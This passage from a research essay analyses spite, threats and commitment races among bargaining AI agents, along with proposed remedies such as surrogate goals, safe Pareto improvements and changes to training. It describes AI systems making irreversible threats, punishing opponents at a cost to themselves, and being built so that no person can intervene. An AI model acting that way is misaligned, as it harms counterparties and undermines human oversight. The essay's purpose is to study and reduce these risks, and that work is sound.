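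Selection also had different effects on different models in an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes (2024), which Hammond and colleagues describe. Later generations of agents inherited the strategies that had succeeded in a repeated social dilemma. Cooperation stayed at around 80 to 90 per cent among agents based on Claude, began at about 70 per cent and fell among those based on GPT-4, and was often below 60 per cent among those based on Gemini. All three models are now old, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones. But the results suggest that the same selection rule can have different effects depending on what a model is like to begin with.

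### How AI agents differ from evolving populations

An opponent could, in principle, read an AI agent's code or run a copy of it to see what it would do. Toughness gained nothing in the earlier bargaining examples when opponents couldn't see it, so giving opponents a way to verify it strengthens the case for toughness.

Being able to read each other's code also helps agents cooperate. Clifton describes Tennenholtz's 2004 program, which cooperates in a single prisoner's dilemma if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two copies cooperate, and neither player could gain by submitting a different program. Like the secret handshake, this weakens the case for toughness that wastes some of what the agents are bargaining over. Both effects may be small for now. Hammond and colleagues report that agents reading each other's code has no practical applications yet, and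 Clifton notes that someone who reads a program still can't be sure the machine will act on its output.

Copies of one model may also meet each other often, since a few similar models will probably power many agents. Suppose one developer's model always demands 0.8 of the pie, everyone else's agents are responsive, and agents meet at random. If the developer's model runs a share *r* of all agents, its copies get nothing from each other and average 0.8(1 − *r*). They would have averaged 0.5 as responsive agents, so they do better by being tough only if *r* is below 0.375. A developer with a large market share therefore has a reason to avoid toughness, unless the copies can recognise each other and split the pie equally.

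A developer may leave a model unchanged for months while customers and rival agents learn how to deal with it. If the model is already tough, this strengthens the case for toughness, because being slow to change can work as a commitment to its demands. But if it gives way too easily, others can learn to exploit it before it changes. Models also adapt within a conversation, and people can rewrite their instructions at any time, so an agent's demands may change even when the underlying model doesn't.

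Finally, people decide which AI agents survive. Hammond and colleagues compare the training of a single model to the development of one organism, and the choices of developers, customers and regulators to natural selection. These people act on what they notice, which may not be what an agent earns. For example, a customer who looked only at completed purchases would choose the toughest of the biased buyers, although it earned no more overall than an unbiased one. Choices like this strengthen selection for toughness, but that selection is weaker if customers count failed negotiations or lose suppliers they wanted to keep, or if regulators ban agents that harm others.

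*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) shows how such selection can work without anyone intending the result. The market favoured language-model agents that gave unhelpful answers and kept their costs low by writing little. Nobody had told the agents what the market rewarded, and they received no feedback, so they couldn't have planned this.

That outcome resembles selfishness rather than spite. But low running costs might also matter in bargaining, because an agent that names a price and refuses to discuss it may be cheaper to run than one that studies its opponent. Stubborn players in Abreu and Sethi's model similarly avoided a penalty for sophistication. This would favour any fixed demand, though, including a demand for half.

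### Racing to commit

An agent that can bind itself has a reason to do so before its opponent does, as in the game of Chicken. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) writes that an agent that chooses actions only for their expected consequences will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating. It will also give in to credible threats, unless it is worried enough about its reputation.

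Whether an agent counts as committing first depends on what each agent knows, not on clock time. An agent that pauses to learn about its opponent may discover a commitment that it then has to accommodate. Each agent therefore has a motive to commit while it knows little, although both would benefit if they learned more before deciding.

Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each commit to punishing bullies but define bullying differently. Suppose they dispute a resource of size 1, of which system A can use at most half and system B can use everything. The Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of their gains, gives each of them 1/2. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most it could get, so A gets 1/3 and B gets 2/3. If each has committed to the solution that favours it, their demands add up to 7/6, so each regards the other as a bully and they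 fight.

One objection is that people seldom make devastating threats, so AI systems may not either. Kokotajlo replies that an AI system might commit itself simply by changing its code, and that some systems may be hard to retaliate against. He isn't certain that this is a big problem.

Winning the race to commit first helps an agent only if its opponents give way, which weakens the argument. An agent known to ignore commitments designed to exploit it removes the reward for making them, just as players with a fixed action removed the reward for spite. Kokotajlo's definition excludes agents that resist threats on principle, so the danger depends on how closely real AI systems fit that definition.

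Clifton explains how transparency can either discourage or encourage these races. A country that watches a rival closely can discover a doomsday device while the rival is still building it, and intervene or decide not to build its own. But a driver in a game of chicken has more reason to throw out the steering wheel if the other driver can see it.

The speed at which AI systems can verify each other's commitments also matters. In a 2026 research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk describes two AI systems that can each bind a successor to demanding 60 per cent of a resource, with a delay before either can verify what the other has done. If each commits at a random moment in the same hour and verification takes six minutes, they will commit less than six minutes apart, and therefore clash, 19 per cent of the time. If verification takes only one minute, the chance falls to about 3 per cent.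 But quicker verification makes it more valuable to commit first, because the other side is more likely to find out in time to give way. If both systems respond by committing within the first ten minutes, the chance of a clash returns to 19 per cent.

Each agent could promise to withdraw its demand if the two demands turned out to be incompatible. The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that this may not work, because an agent known to back down invites large demands. Human oversight raises a similar problem. Hammond and colleagues note that some commitments may be credible only if no person can intervene, which gives people a reason to hand control to a machine. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, for example, was meant to guarantee nuclear retaliation even if the country's leaders were incapacitated.

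### Changing what training rewards

Besides selecting on absolute performance, Macé and colleagues suggest giving agents some reward for benefiting others and replacing zero-sum games with tasks that teach the same skills. They argue that in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, harming the opponent is a direct proxy for doing well.

Zero-sum games don't favour spite over selfishness, however. If a player's own payoff is *x*, the opponent's is −*x*, and a player who gives the opponent's payoff a weight of α values the outcome at

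*x* + α(−*x*) = (1 − α)*x*

For any α below 1, this is highest when *x* is highest, so selfish, spiteful and mildly altruistic players all play the same way and get the same score. Zero-sum training therefore doesn't select between these attitudes, and which one the agent develops depends on chance and on what is easiest for the network to learn. Removing these games may help less than adding tasks in which spite lowers the agent's reward, such as ones where an agent can give up 1 to make another lose 3 and the developer rewards only the agent's own score.

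Macé and colleagues would also remove games that resemble Chicken, where a reputation for spite can make opponents give way. Both changes could have drawbacks. Hammond and colleagues point out that playing against itself was critical to AlphaGo's success in learning to play Go at a superhuman level. Some safety techniques are also competitive, including debate, in which AI systems argue against each other. Macé and colleagues would keep zero-sum training where such techniques need it.

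For agents that learn from people, developers could filter out examples of needless retaliation or ask the people providing examples not to retaliate needlessly. But some punishment is useful, so developers would need to tell deterrence from spite. They could compare how an agent responds to low offers when it will meet the proposer again with how it responds in a single anonymous encounter, where rejection can't deter anyone. Macé and colleagues also suggest searching for situations that provoke conflict and penalising spite there. The search could reveal excessive punishments that ordinary training never triggers.

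Another approach is to reward good conduct alongside task performance. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) uses an evolutionary framework to examine what happens when agents shaped by rewards for performance enter an environment that also rewards conduct. It emphasizes that when the two objectives conflict, how an agent chooses between them may matter as much as the objectives themselves. For example, a small penalty for harming others would achieve little if the reward for winning always outweighed it.

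Nobody knows whether any of these changes would last in an agent whose goals had gone wrong. If motivations that form early in training shape the agent's final goals, developers would have to predict which motivations arise and how they combine. If early motivations make no lasting difference, the final goals depend on what training rewards and which solutions networks tend to find. Rewarding spite less would then help only if the agent's goals ended up close to what training rewarded. Macé and colleagues aren't confident that spite can be reduced in such agents, but they think some of the measures could take little enough effort to be worth trying.

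### Making clashes less destructive

Other proposals leave agents free to bargain hard but limit the damage when they clash. Clifton suggests that agents that might otherwise threaten each other make conditional commitments. Each agent chooses a split that both sides expect to leave them better off than the original contest, and commits to carrying out its threat only if its opponent refuses that split. Neither has to carry out a threat if both use the same method to choose the split, but the proposal can fail if they use different methods, as Kokotajlo's two systems did.

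With a surrogate goal, an agent redirects threats towards something harmless. In Clifton's example, if the target gives in to a threat, it loses 5 and the threatener gains 5. If the target refuses, the threatener carries out the threat and loses 2, while the target loses 10. If the target gives in 80 per cent of the time, it loses 6 on average and the threatener gains 3.6.

Now suppose the target also comes to care about something of no real value, such as whether anyone displays a certain pattern. It responds to threats to display the pattern just as it would to the original threats, and the threatener loses only 1.9 by displaying it. The threatener prefers this threat and gains 3.62 on average. The target loses only 4, because carried-out threats no longer do real harm. The target must still give in as often as before, or the threatener will return to the original threat.

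A spiteful threatener could undermine this arrangement. If it has an α of −1/2 and cares about the target's original interests, carrying out the original threat is worth −2 + 5 = 3 to it, while displaying the pattern is worth −1.9, so it would rather do real harm. Surrogate goals are therefore likely to work better if developers also reduce spite.

According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in 2016 and later developed the more general idea of safe Pareto improvements. These are changes to the way agents bargain that leave all of them better off, whatever their original strategies were. For example, two countries might make the same demands as before but agree to accept the result of a simulated war if talks fail. They could do this without agreeing on a fair division. In the earlier dispute over a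 territory worth 1, each country could expect 0.3 from a real war but 0.5 from a simulated one, because the simulation would do no damage.

If failing to agree does less harm, however, agents have less reason to moderate their demands, and clashes can become so much more common that everyone is worse off. In Ellingsen's population of responsive players and greedy ones who demand 0.8, the greedy share settled at 60 per cent and everyone averaged 0.32 when two greedy players got nothing from each other. If an agreed fallback gives each of them 0.1 instead, the greedy share rises to 75 per cent and the average falls to 0.275. If the fallback is worth 0.2, which is what they would have got by conceding, responsive players disappear and everyone averages 0.2.

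According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda, agents may raise their demands if they expect a fallback, and others may then refuse to take part. The agenda considers requiring an agent to make the same demands as if its opponent hadn't taken part. A stricter condition would require the same demands as if the agent had known in advance that its opponent wouldn't take part. An agent that plans ahead might be able to bind itself to such a condition, but selection wouldn't enforce it, because users would still copy whichever agents got better results. Safe Pareto improvements therefore seem better suited to a few powerful systems that choose how to bargain than to a large market where strategies spread through imitation.

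Today's models may not be ready to use safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) either. The Center's researchers have found current models mostly poor at reasoning about SPIs, though they describe this evidence as anecdotal. In *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning*, DiGiovanni (2026) plans tests for behaviour that would rule out SPIs. Such behaviour could include making an irreversible commitment without considering the alternatives.

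### Would a less spiteful agent get worse deals?

If opponents concede more to spiteful agents, removing an agent's spite could leave it with worse deals. This would be bad for people if the agent shared their values. Macé and colleagues expect the effect to be small, because opponents may know too little about the agent's preferences to react or may have committed themselves already. They also think reducing spite will matter most when an agent doesn't share human values, in which case a worse deal for the agent needn't be bad for people.

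The point about opponents' ignorance also weakens part of the original argument, since Macé and colleagues acknowledge that the models don't favour spite when nobody can observe it. Suppose the ultimatum responder with an α of −1/2 gets 1/3 from proposers who recognise his spite, but the others offer him 0.2. He rejects their offers and gets nothing from them, while a selfish responder would accept 0.2 from everyone.

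| Proposers who recognise the spite | Spiteful responder earns | Selfish responder earns | Effect of removing spite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.30 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| 60% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.10 | 0.20 | +0.10 |

When developers remove an agent's spite, the agent loses the same advantage that would have led selection to favour spite. If opponents rarely recognise spite, the agent loses nothing, but spite is then unlikely to have evolved as a commitment device.

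The reply is stronger if training differs from deployment. Training partners might face the same agent thousands of times and learn to give way to it, whereas strangers who meet it after release might not know how it behaves. Spite that helped the agent in training would then bring it no benefit. The opposite could happen if an agent gained a public reputation. The reply is more convincing for spite that came from ranking, imitation or faulty generalisation, because such spite doesn't depend on being visible.

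The point about earlier commitments seems sound. An opponent who can no longer change its demand won't improve its offer to a spiteful agent, so spite can only make a clash more likely. The point about agents that don't share human values is less reassuring, because developers must decide how to train an agent before they know whether it will share those values.

Developers may also be able to preserve an agent's bargaining position without making it spiteful. If opponents could verify that an agent would reject any offer below 1/3, they would offer it as much as the spiteful responder. Unlike that responder, the agent would not be motivated to harm anyone when there was nothing to bargain over.
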